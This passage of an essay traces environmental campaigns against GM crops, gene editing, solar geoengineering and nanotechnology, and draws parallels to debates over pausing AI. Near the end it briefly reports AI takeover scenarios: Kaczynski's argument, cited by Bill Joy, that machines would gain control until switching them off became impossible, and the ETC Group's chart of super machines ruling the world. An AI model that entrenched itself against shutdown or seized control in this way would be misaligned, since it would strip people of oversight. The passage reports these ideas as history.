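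Rifkin mostly won delays. A private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, obtained a permit for a similar product from the Environmental Protection Agency, and the court upheld it, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). In December 1986 another judge dismissed Rifkin's challenge to the government's whole framework for biotechnology, Byrne reported in *Suits on Biotech Rules Dismissed*. Monterey County in California banned the frost test, so the company moved it. On 24 April 1987 a technician in a protective suit sprayed a strawberry plot in Brentwood, after intruders had pulled up many of the plants overnight. No one detected any harm from the bacteria, and the company never brought the product to market.

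*Biotechnology Through the Eyes of an Opponent* (Naik, 2000) follows Rifkin's campaign from the courts to the patent office. Farmers' groups and development charities were developing similar objections in the 1980s, so a small network of critics already had its arguments when engineered crops reached the market.

### The European campaign

Genetically modified crops reached Europe months after a food safety scandal. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. That autumn ships brought the first American harvest of Roundup Ready soybeans, which Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Because American traders had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, and much processed food contains soy, shoppers could neither identify the modified beans nor avoid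 them. Greenpeace activists protested as the ships came into port.

Another product from the same year suggests that the gene transfer itself did not put everyone off. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold purée made from GM tomatoes in labelled tins, at a lower price than the alternative. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins before the chains dropped it amid the uproar of 1999. Unlike the soybeans, the purée had an obvious benefit, a label and a rival product on the same shelf.

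In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro draw on interviews with both sides to try to explain how a small movement beat a large industry. They attribute the result partly to the network of critics, who had spent years building a shared understanding of the issue, and partly to the culture of the biotechnology firms, whose staff believed in their products so firmly that they attributed objections to ignorance. But the book gives much of the credit to the way Europeans buy food. A few supermarket chains dominated each national market, sold many goods under their own names and competed for customers' trust. GM ingredients brought them no extra sales, so a chain lost little by banning them, and once one had done so its rivals looked careless. The British frozen-food chain Iceland banned them first, in 1998, and most big British supermarkets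 had followed by the end of 1999. American retailers were more scattered and faced less pressure, and the same arguments achieved much less there.

Kitschelt argued that the success of anti-nuclear movements depended on how open and how strong each state was. Schurman and Munro add that industries can also be open or closed. Activists could persuade grocers even when they could not persuade the European Commission. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for AI, which would be a buyer that every seller depends on and that would lose little by refusing the product.

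Monsanto's history and conduct made it easier to campaign against genetically modified crops. The company had once produced PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and was one of the makers of Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Its contracts stopped farmers from saving seed for the next season, and it sued those who did. In 1998 it tried to buy a seed company that co-owned a patent on sterile seeds, which campaigners named "Terminator". That summer it ran an advertising campaign to reassure the British public, but the campaign mostly annoyed people. In October 1999, just after Monsanto promised not to commercialise sterile seeds, its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference by video link that people had widely seen the company's enthusiasm as "condescension or indeed arrogance".

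### A moratorium and a treaty

European governments responded by stopping approvals, and the EU authorised no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. The environment ministers of France and Italy, Dominique Voynet and Edo Ronchi, were both Greens. The halt never became law, so it is called a *de facto* moratorium.

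The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approving GM crops. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. By then the EU had passed its labelling and tracing rules and started approving products again, mostly for import. Meeting the conditions did not end the dispute. Several countries kept national bans, and since 2015 EU law has let governments refuse to grow an approved crop without giving a scientific reason. More than half of them have done so. The only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially is one insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. AI safety advocates who want a pause until developers can show that their systems are safe should expect a similar dispute to continue after developers meet the conditions, because some supporters of a conditional halt do not want the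 conditions met.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, agreed in January 2000 and in force since September 2003, applied the same caution in international law. An exporter must get the importing country's informed consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed. Grain for food or animal feed faces lighter rules. Following the precautionary principle, a country may refuse an import even if the science on its risks is uncertain. The treaty leaves out most medicines because it does not apply to human pharmaceuticals already covered by other international agreements or organisations. The United States, the largest grower of GM crops, never joined.

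### Why insulin escaped

Eli Lilly's engineered insulin went on sale in the United States in 1982. Bacteria carrying a human gene made it in steel tanks, and the finished drug contained no living organisms. Diabetics, who had previously injected insulin from pigs and cattle, knew why they needed the drug and could discuss it with a doctor. Anyone who campaigned against it would have had to face them. GM soybeans, however, grew in the open, where pollen and spilled seed can travel, and they mainly benefited Monsanto and the farmers who could control weeds more easily.

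Patents alone can't explain the difference, since drug companies also hold many of them. But many farmers saved seed from one harvest to plant the next, and seed patents took that option away. Drug patents didn't have the same effect on diabetics, who don't expect to make their own insulin.

The exception was insulin in Frankfurt, where the chemical company Hoechst planned a plant in the 1980s to make it with engineered bacteria. Local residents and Greens fought the project, and a court stopped it in 1989 because Germany had no law on genetic engineering. Parliament passed one the next year, but the plant did not start production until 1998. In this case, as with crops, people had to live near the engineered organisms. The German Greens later came to accept genetic engineering in medicine but continued to oppose it in farming.

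European surveys show a similar split in public opinion. In early 2010, the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that 61 per cent of respondents disagreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged and 23 per cent agreed, while 64 per cent approved of gene therapy as long as laws regulated it. The questions were worded differently, so the gap is only approximate. George Gaskell, a social psychologist who long led the analysis of these surveys, found in the 1996 round that usefulness and moral acceptability predicted support better than perceived risk did. People accepted risk in a product they thought useful, while moral doubt acted as a veto. The 2010 survey also asked about apples that resist disease. About 55 per cent supported adding the gene from a wild apple, but only 33 per cent supported taking it from another species.

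### The case against the campaign

The campaigners have lost the argument on food safety. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 studies and found no good evidence that GM crops on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. The European Commission had reached a similar view in 2010, after funding 130 research projects over 25 years. GM crops have often benefited farmers too. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and calculated that GM crops had on average cut pesticide use by 37 per cent, raised yields by 22 per cent and increased farmers' profits by 68 per cent. The gains were larger for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones, and larger in poor countries than in rich ones.

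Critics of the campaign against genetically modified crops cite Golden Rice as their main example. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, two scientists working in Switzerland and Germany, engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within twelve months. The inventors published the first version in 2000 and arranged for poor farmers to get the seed without paying royalties. Greenpeace objected that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A. In 2005, researchers at the seed company Syngenta produced a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, which made that objection out of date.

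In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter calling on Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. They asked how many poor people must die before the world considers this a "crime against humanity". In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman had estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. Some campaigners had already changed sides, including Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who apologised in 2013 for tearing up GM crops.

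### The campaigners' reply

Greenpeace denied that it had blocked Golden Rice. It said that the rice had failed as a solution after two decades of work, that companies were using it to win approval for more profitable crops, and that varied diets would do more for the poor. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover partly supported Greenpeace's denial, tracing much of the delay to breeding. The variety scientists first chose for the Philippines yielded less than its parent, so they had to start again with another. Activists also bear some blame, because opponents destroyed a field trial there in 2013. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by a farmers' network and Greenpeace, and told the government to halt planting until it had proof of safety.

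Campaigners have a stronger argument about farming. Spraying one weedkiller over huge areas year after year bred weeds that survive it, which the National Academies called a major agricultural problem. American farmers then went back to older chemicals. One of them, dicamba, drifted onto neighbouring land and damaged more than three million acres of soybeans in 2017. Campaigners also point out that four companies now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed, so a farmer who dislikes one supplier's terms has few alternatives.

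The safety reviews do not refute these arguments, because a crop can be safe to eat and still tie a farmer to one company's chemicals. But campaigners did not rely on these arguments alone. Supermarkets gave in largely because shoppers feared for their health, and talk of "Frankenstein food" caused more of that fear than any analysis of seed markets did. Many AI safety advocates remember the campaign for its bad toxicology, while Greens remember it as a defence of farmers.

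### Gene editing reopens the argument

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the existing GM rules covered such plants, and the Commission proposed looser rules in 2023. The Parliament approved the plan by 307 to 263 in its first vote, in February 2024, with the Greens and the Left almost unanimously against, according to e-mc2.gr's *European Parliament adopts its position on gene-edited plants*. The Parliament accepted the final text without amendments on 17 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) confirms that this completed the law.

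EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) explains that the rules divide plants made with these "new genomic techniques" into two classes. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have checked that a plant qualifies, the law treats it as conventional. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the strict GM rules, which require risk assessment and labelling and let countries ban cultivation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide can't enter the lighter class, so the two traits behind most of the earlier dispute over GM crops stay under the strict rules. Organic farmers may not use plants from either class.

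Green politicians objected mainly to corporate power. Greens/EFA's *From lab to fork without anyone's knowledge* (2026), a statement from the Parliament's group of Greens and regionalists, says the decision breaches the precautionary principle and gives a few multinationals more control of the food system. Cristina Guarda, a member of the group, said the law contradicts itself by treating the plants as ordinary when companies want to avoid safety checks and as inventions when they want patents. In APA-OTS's *Waitz/Grüne* (2026), a press release, the Austrian Green Thomas Waitz said that champagne corks were popping at Bayer and Monsanto, although Bayer had bought Monsanto eight years earlier and dropped the name.

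In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), Friends of the Earth Europe claimed that the Parliament had freed the new plants from all safety checks, tracing and labelling. That is an exaggeration, because NGT-2 plants keep all three, and NGT-1 varieties must appear in a public database and on the labels of seed bags. The claim is fair from a shopper's point of view, though, because food from NGT-1 plants will carry no label. The campaigners also lost on patents. Adami (2026) recalls in *Neue Gentechnik-Regeln in der EU* that the Parliament had earlier demanded a ban on patenting such plants, but the final text allows patents except on traits that occur in nature. Bosse (2026) reports in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation* that last-minute attempts to reopen the question failed.

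Most Green members voted together. On one of the amendments defeated in June 2026, 40 voted in favour, 4 voted against and 2 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). In an earlier vote on a resolution against an old-style GM maize, the 49 Greens who took part were unanimous, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*. Nearly all members of The Left supported the June amendment, as did 22 of the 26 voting members of Europe of Sovereign Nations, the furthest-right group in the chamber. In Luxembourg's delegation, Adami notes, the Green Tilly Metz voted against the new rules alongside a Socialist and a national conservative.

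The liberals' negotiator on the law was Pascal Canfin, a former Green minister in France and former head of WWF France. Canfin presents the techniques as a tool for sustainability, and the liberal group argues that hardier crops will need fewer pesticides (Petre, 2026, *Parliament gives final green light to new genomic techniques legislation*). Others with similar views have stayed inside Green parties. In June 2020 a group of German Greens that included Theresia Bauer, then science minister of Baden-Württemberg, called for a looser law on gene editing. The party's congress that November kept strict approval and labelling but supported research. In Finland a science and technology association within the Greens has argued for both nuclear power and genetic engineering. As with nuclear power, the dissenters tend to put climate change first and trust scientific assessments, and they are still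 a minority in most parties.

### Engineering wild species

Conservationists now have to decide whether to support genetic engineering projects that don't involve Monsanto. An imported fungus nearly wiped out the American chestnut a century ago, and scientists have given the tree a wheat gene that helps it tolerate the disease. Others want to alter mosquitoes so that they stop spreading malaria, including the bird malaria that is killing off Hawaii's native honeycreepers. One proposed tool is the gene drive, which makes nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit a chosen gene, so the gene can spread through a whole wild population.

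In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and more than a thousand NGOs, voted on a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. The motion failed by a single vote at the union's congress in Abu Dhabi. Members did adopt the union's first policy on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for human purposes, which calls for precaution and case-by-case assessment. Most projects to engineer wild species offer no seed company a profit, and the intended beneficiary is often the species itself or the forest around it. But the organisms would be released into the open, and nobody could recall them. Members were almost evenly divided on a case where the objection to corporate profit mostly didn't apply and the objection to release was at its strongest.

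## Why do most environmental groups reject solar geoengineering while a few support research?

IUCN members passed a resolution on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate or the oceans, at the same congress where they came within one vote of a moratorium on engineered wild species. In the resolution (IUCN, 2025), they noted with concern that outdoor research is growing and could lead to "undesirable technology development and lock-in". Many environmental groups oppose all outdoor research on solar geoengineering. The German Greens, by contrast, support research on gene editing.

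### How it would cool the planet

The best-studied method of solar geoengineering, stratospheric aerosol injection, would imitate the effect of large volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, it threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where the gas formed a haze of reflective droplets. The Earth cooled by about half a degree Celsius for more than a year. Aircraft could maintain a similar haze by releasing sulphur or another material about 20 kilometres up. Another proposal is to whiten low clouds over the ocean by spraying sea salt into them. Interest in both methods grew after 2006, when the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for work on the ozone layer, called for research.

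Dimming sunlight would not fully cancel the effects of carbon dioxide. Rainfall responds differently to sunlight and to greenhouse gases, so the planet would still have different weather even if it returned to its old average temperature. In one set of simulations described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the planet cooled unevenly and a "warming hole" could open over the North Atlantic. The ozone layer might recover more slowly, and the oceans would keep growing more acidic.

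The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so someone would have to keep releasing droplets until greenhouse gas levels fell. If a war or a change of government stopped the flights, the masked warming would arrive within years instead of decades, too fast for many ecosystems and farmers to adjust. Researchers call this termination shock. They also worry about moral hazard, meaning that the prospect of artificial cooling could weaken the pressure to cut emissions.

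Solar geoengineering's low cost makes it harder to settle who decides whether to use it. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year for its first fifteen years, which dozens of governments could afford. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes Portia Adade Williams of Ghana's state research council, who said at a September 2026 workshop that if President Trump wanted to reflect sunlight, "tomorrow or next week we could be heading to deployment". That timetable is too short, since no existing aircraft can carry enough material into the stratosphere, but no treaty would clearly stop a country that built aircraft that could. Localism does not help much either, because no district could keep out a haze that covers the planet the way the farmers at Wyhl kept out a reactor.

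### Hands Off Mother Earth

The first organised opposition came from people who had fought Monsanto. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation, had coined the name "Terminator" for sterile seeds when it was called the Rural Advancement Foundation International. In April 2010 it helped launch Hands Off Mother Earth at a climate conference in Bolivia. HOME Alliance's *Hands Off Mother Earth! (HOME) Manifesto* lists Indigenous peoples' organisations and groups that work on human rights and gender among the campaign's members. When 110 organisations relaunched the campaign in 2018, Geoengineering Monitor listed Friends of the Earth International and La Via Campesina, the international movement of small farmers, among the press contacts.

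The campaigners' first big success had come in October 2010, when the governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nagoya, Japan. Their decision, reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, invites governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and the environmental, social and economic risks have been duly considered. Small studies in a controlled setting are exempt if they are needed to gather specific data and have been thoroughly assessed beforehand.

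Campaigners call this a moratorium, and the HOME Alliance (2025) says that it prohibits deployment. But the text only "invites" governments to act, and the United States never ratified the convention. Governments nonetheless reaffirmed the text in 2012 and again in 2024, when, as ETC Group (2024) reports, they also urged one another to make sure that countries carry it out. Because the halt lasts until the science is adequate, it seems to require somebody to do the science, and both sides have argued since about how much of it can happen outdoors.

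### Two balloons

A British project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, studied whether a balloon could hold up a hose to pump particles into the stratosphere. For a first trial in October 2011, the engineers planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and spray water. The water couldn't have affected the climate, but the ETC Group and more than 50 other organisations asked the government to cancel the trial because they saw it as the first step towards the full-sized machine. The research councils funding SPICE postponed the trial so that the team could consult the public.

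In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, cancelled the trial, though the modelling and laboratory work continued. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application filed before the project began. Most of the team had learned of the application only a year into the work. It mattered to critics who already suspected that public research would end in private ownership.

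Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was meant to go further. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues wanted to release up to two kilograms of a material such as chalk dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up, then steer the balloon back through the plume to see how the particles behaved. They planned to test only the equipment in June 2021, from a space centre near Kiruna in Arctic Sweden, and to consult the public before any later flight that would release particles.

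Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023) recounts that nobody had consulted them about the flight, and that the Saami Council took a public stance once it found out. In February 2021 the council and Swedish environmental organisations demanded that the project's advisory committee cancel the flight. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* describes aerosol injection as a "mega-technofix" that risks catastrophic consequences. Its *Petition* says that solar geoengineering "puts humans as masters of nature" and calls the test a step towards legitimising the technology, an objection that did not depend on the flight itself being dangerous. The council's vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, said that it was not against science in general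 and wanted Indigenous peoples to be part of the discussion.

The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight a few weeks later. Like the British supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients, the company lost little by cancelling. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, and the Saami Council welcomed the decision.

### A proposal for non-use

In January 2022 a group of academics asked governments for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. According to the Institute of Development Studies' *Scientists call for international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering*, governments would stop their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, promise not to deploy systems that others had developed, and oppose the technology in international bodies. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*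 (2026) describes this as a call to end public funding for scientific research into the field. That overstates the proposal, because the letter says the agreement would not prohibit atmospheric or climate research as such.

More than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the call for a non-use agreement by January 2026, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. Governments have taken up parts of the proposal. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in 2023, after an American start-up released sulphur from balloons there. Africa's environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism the same year and renewed the call in 2025. Their position weakens the argument that hot, poor countries, which suffer most from warming, have the most to gain from the technology. EU ministers have called for a moratorium on deployment without deciding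 whether the subject merits more research.

According to the same article, governments that oppose solar geoengineering tend to stress legal duties, precaution and the threat to emission cuts. Academics more often doubt that anyone could govern the technology, while campaign groups stress colonial history and injustice. The campaign published this account itself, but an independent explanation is consistent with it. In *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering*, Davies (2026) considers whether opposition to research is best explained by fears about safety and governance, confidence in fast emission cuts, or concern about the society that geoengineering would produce, and finds the last most plausible. If Davies is right, better data on rainfall or ozone would persuade few opponents.

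### The split in one document

The Climate Action Network, which has more than 1,500 member organisations, adopted a joint position in September 2019. Its members agree unanimously that reflecting sunlight is no substitute for cutting emissions. The network's *Position on Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* (2019) also "strongly opposes" both deployment and outdoor experiments, but an endnote records three dissenters, all American. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) thought small, transparent field studies were prudent. The Union of Concerned Scientists would accept small experiments only if they were independently overseen and posed negligible risks.

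EDF has since started a programme to fund research on the effects of stratospheric aerosols. Dilling, who heads the programme, explains in *Why it's time to explore the potential impacts of Solar Radiation Modification* (2024) that EDF does not support deployment and hopes governments will eventually take over the research. *Studying the impacts of Solar Radiation Modification* describes the first grants, which fund studies of how past volcanic eruptions and wildfires affected ecosystems, farming and water, without releasing anything. EDF promises to publish its grants, data and donors. The donors include Outlier Projects, the philanthropic organisation of Mike Schroepfer, a former chief technology officer of Meta. This connection is unlikely to reassure people who distrust the technology industry.

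Most of the groups that back research rely on scientists and lawyers, while most of the groups against it organise communities, a division that has reappeared over AI. One exception among the geoengineering groups is the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, a grassroots group in the eastern United States that is separate from the international Climate Action Network. It supports government-funded research and limited testing. Its statement of principles, in *Reflecting Sunlight Away From Earth*, rules out any work for the military or for commercial use. Distrust of corporations can therefore lead a group to demand publicly funded research rather than a ban.

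Branches of the big federations have not always agreed. Friends of the Earth's American branch attacked the US National Academy of Sciences in 2015 for supporting research, complaining that some people "continue to grasp at these techno-fixes" (Friends of the Earth, 2015). Friends of the Earth International joined the ETC Group's campaign, but the British branch at one time took a different view of outdoor research. Greenpeace UK's *Geoengineering* rejects outdoor trials under present conditions, saying that strong rules and full transparency worldwide must come first and that neither exists. This refusal is conditional, but in practice it is close to a ban because worldwide rules are a long way off.

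Environmental groups therefore disagree about less than their language suggests. Hardly any want to deploy the technology now, and few campaign to stop computer modelling. They disagree about small outdoor experiments, and whether the people running them could stop there. Salata Institute (2024), a Harvard study, says this disagreement divides the American environmental community, and that the community has unusual influence over the future of such research worldwide.

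### Would research make deployment more likely?

Opponents argue that a small experiment can reveal little about the main danger. Releasing two kilograms of dust can show how particles clump together, but not how a permanent haze would change the Indian monsoon. Only a release over much of the planet for many years could show that, and such a test would amount to deployment. Opponents also object that small tests produce hardware, expertise and people whose careers depend on the next step. The Climate Action Network said in 2019 that the experiments then planned dealt with developing the technology, not with its environmental or social effects.

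The HOME Alliance also objects to how solar geoengineering would be governed. Somebody would have to run the system without a break for generations, perhaps centuries. The alliance sees no evidence in human history that institutions could govern it stably for that long, and it expects superpowers and very large companies to refuse democratic control over it. Research could not remove this objection even in principle, because experiments cannot show who will hold power that far in the future.

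Supporters of research answer that ignorance is also a risk. NRDC's *Ignorance Is Not an Option* argues that a cooled planet should be compared with one that keeps warming, not with a safe one. The technology is cheap enough that someone may try it in a crisis, and without public research the rest of the world would have to judge the attempt from the operator's own figures. NRDC opposes deployment for now and wants rules to develop alongside the science. Research could also reveal reasons not to use the technology. NRDC has said that research will "help avoid unfounded optimism", according to The New York Times' *Environmental Group to Study Effects of Artificially Cooling Earth*.

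Opponents weaken their case by relying on findings about rainfall, ozone and termination shock that came from research, most of it modelling. Supporters have a weak point too, because they can't promise that governments will wait for good rules once the method looks workable, and so far there is little sign that the rules will come first. The evidence on moral hazard is also thin. The Chesapeake group replies that clean energy is now cheap enough to displace fossil fuels anyway. But *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a former Trump adviser made an argument campaigners had warned about for years, that research into the technology might provide a temporary lifeline for fossil fuels.

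The dispute between AI researchers who oppose a pause and supporters of Scher's proposed treaty partly resembles the one over geoengineering research. But researchers can simulate geoengineering on a computer without changing the atmosphere, while in AI the computing is itself the development.

### New money

Britain is again spending public money on solar geoengineering research. The American Academy reports that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund ambitious projects, committed £57 million in 2025 to 26 projects, including a few small outdoor experiments. ARIA (2026) said in April that it had confirmed no British sites for these experiments. Any experiment must first go through meetings with local communities, who can ask for changes, then a published environmental and legal assessment and review by an independent committee. These steps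 look like a response to SPICE and SCoPEx, where consultation came late or not at all.

Private firms don't have to follow any of this. In October 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up developing reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors betting that governments will one day pay for cooling. Critics object to the company's secrecy. The campaigns against SPICE and SCoPEx may have made this problem worse. Opponents could target those projects because they announced their plans publicly, while a company with patient investors can work in secret for years. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that the experiments that met strong resistance were the publicly visible ones.

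Opponents are monitoring research funding. In *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, Chalmin (2026) warns readers of the campaign website Geoengineering Monitor that funding for high-altitude research is growing massively. In October 2026 more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Reykjavik. Heatmap reported that they were deeply divided about money, governance and deployment. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the meeting, said the matter was urgent because the world had passed every threshold at which the existing approach could lead to a safe climate.

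### Bans from the right

While environmental groups debated solar geoengineering, conservative US legislators began to ban it. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have outlawed the deliberate release of substances into the air to change the weather or the sunlight. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the latest session, and only one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026). The federation, which supports research, blames misinformation for the bills. Many of their supporters believe in "chemtrails", the theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals the authorities secretly spray on the public. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, has endorsed state bans. In Germany, the far-right Alternative for Germany, which denies that people are warming the climate, has also raised concerns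 about reflecting sunlight.

These laws give the HOME Alliance much of what it asks for, but for reasons that most of its members would reject. Conservatives who doubt climate change can oppose the same experiment as campaigners who fear it, much as people from both camps now oppose data centres. Friends of the Earth's American branch and the Center for Biological Diversity have instead asked the federal government to require anyone who conducts geoengineering to file a detailed public report beforehand, arguing that secrecy feeds public distrust (Day, *Environmental Groups Demand Transparency over Geoengineering Experiments*).

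On 20 October 2026 the Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska, which has nearly 60,000 people, passed a law that requires anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and obtain a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. The borough acted after a company called Rainmaker tested cloud seeding, an older technique for producing rain, near the town of Homer that summer without warning residents. The city council of Alameda, California, by contrast, had responded to a surprise experiment with sea-salt spray in 2024 by stopping it. NRDC could support a permit law like Kenai's, but the HOME Alliance probably could not, because it thinks that nobody can govern solar geoengineering and a permit would imply that somebody can.

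## What did environmental groups make of nanotechnology and AI before 2020?

The ETC Group asked governments to halt nanotechnology when it hardly existed, seven years before the group helped launch the campaign against geoengineering. Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually less than 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Some of its enthusiasts had warned that it might destroy all life, and by 2000 that warning had become mixed up with a fear of intelligent machines. Two decades before the 2023 pause letter, environmental groups therefore had to decide how seriously to take a hypothetical catastrophe.

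### Grey goo

The warning came from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", invisibly small robots that would build objects atom by atom. One robot working alone would need longer than the history of the world to make something the size of a pinhead, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. If each copy took a thousand seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) quotes Drexler's estimate that the copies, a mass he called "gray goo", would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two. The estimate holds only if they never run short of raw material or energy.

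Many chemists thought assemblers were impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize in chemistry, said that a robot's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Others thought the machines were possible but an accident was unlikely. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, compared a runaway replicator to a car that can drive off-road and refuel itself from tree sap. He thought someone might build such a replicator with enough effort, but was unlikely to do so by mistake, so he worried more about weapons.

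Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share the danger that they can multiply. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many. He also warned that a small group could cause a disaster with these technologies, because they would require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

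Joy also saw some merit in a passage about AI by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines would therefore not have to seize power.

Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that their development was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Many AI developers who oppose a pause still give a similar answer.

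### The ETC Group asks for a halt

The ETC Group had wanted a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles since mid-2002, according to its *Nanotech* (2004). In *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, it demanded that governments immediately stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, while the world assessed their effects. It also demanded that work on assemblers not proceed "even in the laboratory" until society broadly understood it.

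The case against nanomaterials rested on ordinary toxicology. Researchers had found nanoparticles in the livers of laboratory animals. A substance that is harmless in bulk can behave differently as very fine particles, because a much larger share of its atoms is at the surface. Regulators in rich countries had no procedure for checking this. The ETC Group also invoked the precautionary principle and said that whoever proposed a new technology should bear the burden of proof.

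The group's broader objection was to ownership. Companies were already patenting uses of new carbon molecules, and the group feared that a few companies would control the ingredients of everything else. It argued that industrial revolutions since the Renaissance had at first made many poor people poorer. It also said that the introduction of a new technology is "not inevitable", which contradicted Kurzweil.

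The ETC Group did not rely on Drexler being right. It thought the greater danger might be "green goo", organisms engineered for industrial work that keep reproducing. Its chart of possible disasters also included an AI takeover, in which super machines would come to manage complex human and environmental systems, and then either rule the world themselves or serve a corporate elite that did. The chart put both outcomes in the same box, though AI safety advocates usually treat them as separate problems.

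One of its arguments was that it was "bad science" to dismiss any research with so much money and so many companies behind it. This argument was weak, because firms may invest in a technology they want even if nobody can build it.

Industry figures told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that the report raised important questions but reached misguided recommendations. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that took assemblers seriously and worried about their misuse, also objected. In a statement on Nanotechnology Now, it said a global shutdown would push research underground and could create a dangerous black market. The Center expected the most powerful form of the technology and wanted it developed with care, while the group asking for a ban was at least as worried about dust and patents as about assemblers.

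### What Greenpeace commissioned

In April and May 2002 Greenpeace and the magazine *New Scientist* held four public debates on technology. Greenpeace (2002) asked the speakers at one debate whether people would notice that they had "handed over power and control of our lives to our creations". The organisers found few people who could give an overview of the subject, so Greenpeace paid for one from Imperial College London. *Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (Arnall, 2003), the resulting report, covered nanotechnology, AI and robotics.

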